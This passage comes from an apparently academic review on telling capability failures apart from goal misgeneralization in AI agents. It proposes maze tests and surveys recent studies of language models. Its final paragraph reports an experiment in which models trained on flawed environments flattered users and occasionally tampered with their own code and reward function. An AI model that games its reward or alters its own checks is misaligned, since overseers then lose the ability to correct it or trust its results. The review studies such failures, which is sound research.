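For the key-collecting agent, the tuning test would involve further training in mazes with surplus keys and training a new agent in the same mazes. The original agent can already navigate, pick up keys and open chests, so it would probably reach a good score much sooner than the new one. If it didn't, its failure would count as one of capability under Shah and colleagues' definition, even though it collects keys efficiently. The comparison should also include an unfamiliar task of equal difficulty, like Marosi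 and Antal's scrambled chess rule, to show that the agent is prepared for the maze task in particular.

### Situations that separate the rivals

At least four goals could explain the surplus keys: opening chests (with a false belief about how many keys that takes), picking up keys, holding keys, or picking up keys and opening chests for their own sakes. Holding keys and picking them up are different goals because opening a chest uses up a key. Three small mazes would help to tell the four apart:

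| Goal | Holds one key, chest nearby, no other keys | Holds one key, time to reach either a chest or another key | Holds no keys, one key nearby, no chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open chests | Opens it | Goes to the chest | No preference |
| Pick up keys | No preference | Goes to the key | Takes it |
| Hold keys | Avoids it | Goes to the key | Takes it |
| Both keys and chests | Opens it | Depends on their relative value | Takes it |

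These predictions assume that the agent understands each maze. An agent that wants chests but believes it always needs more keys might go for the key in the second maze. Running the same maze with different amounts of time left would help, because an agent that wants chests has no use for another key if it can see that it has time for only one object. But the agent may not be able to tell how much time is left, and then its choice doesn't show whether it wants keys or misjudges their use.

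The third maze needs a baseline, since an agent with no preference will sometimes take the key by accident. The maze is also unlike anything in training, where chests were plentiful. If the agent stops there, its behavior doesn't fit any of the three goals that value keys. Stopping fits a goal of only opening chests, but it could also mean that the unfamiliar maze confused the agent.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built this kind of disagreement into their minimax regret experiments and measured each agent's success at both the intended and the proxy goal. Their work covers most of the procedure, but they didn't tune the failed agents to see what those agents could still learn.

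### How far recent studies go

Everitt and colleagues made the most direct attempt to separate what a language model can do from what it does. They asked models to build one tall tower and, in another task, to divide three to five blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version of the second task, the models also had to build the two towers, while each action had a 20 percent chance of being replaced by a random one and each status message had a 20 percent chance of including an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

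GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when someone else had specified them. When it also had to plan the towers, it did no better than the other models, so it scored lower on goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash didn't do the full task perfectly either, but they came close to what their abilities allowed and scored very high. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something about the model and not just the task. These models are now old, so the method is more interesting than the scores.

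The method estimates ability from separate subtasks, whereas Shah and colleagues would use tuning. It therefore assumes that a model knows how to combine the subtasks and tries harder on a short subtask than on a long task. If the first assumption fails, a low score may reflect bad planning. Everitt and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though some needed a hint that their first arrangement of the blocks might not be the best.

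A low score is also not evidence of any particular rival goal. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro noted that it should probably measure each block several times, but continued to measure each only once. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have fine-tuned models to keep their outputs short or to finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measurement. But they measured only how well models pursue the goal in the prompt. Testing for goal misgeneralization would also require scoring the models on finishing promptly and showing that pursuing this goal worked well in training but not in the new setting. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, though not to the level its abilities allowed.

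Arghal and colleagues also tested their language model's capabilities first, because an agent that consistently fails may be unable to do the task. They then changed the grids without making them harder, and the model did about as well as before. It did worse on harder grids, which suggests that many of its failures there came from a lack of ability. They also checked whether the model's activations contained information relevant to the goal before and after it reasoned. The study combines behavioural and internal evidence, but the goal again came from the prompt, so it didn't examine whether training had taught the model a different one.

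Other recent work uses the two categories without measuring them separately. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that set themselves targets and plan how to reach them. Some of these agents wrongly judge impossible targets to be feasible. The thesis applies Langosco and colleagues' distinction only in retrospect. It argues that correcting these judgements reduces both kinds of failure, because the agent better understands what it can reach and is less likely to choose a bad target. If one repair can fix both, its success doesn't show which kind of failure the agent had.

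Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* classifies an experiment on language models as a combination of a faulty reward and goal misgeneralization. Researchers trained the models in environments with small flaws that the models could exploit, for example by telling users what they wanted to hear. The models occasionally went on to tamper with their own code and change their reward function. Most of the definitions don't cover this case, because they assume that the training reward was correct. The result of the first step would also depend on which reward function the researcher used to score the tampering, since the altered function might give it a high score and the original a low one.
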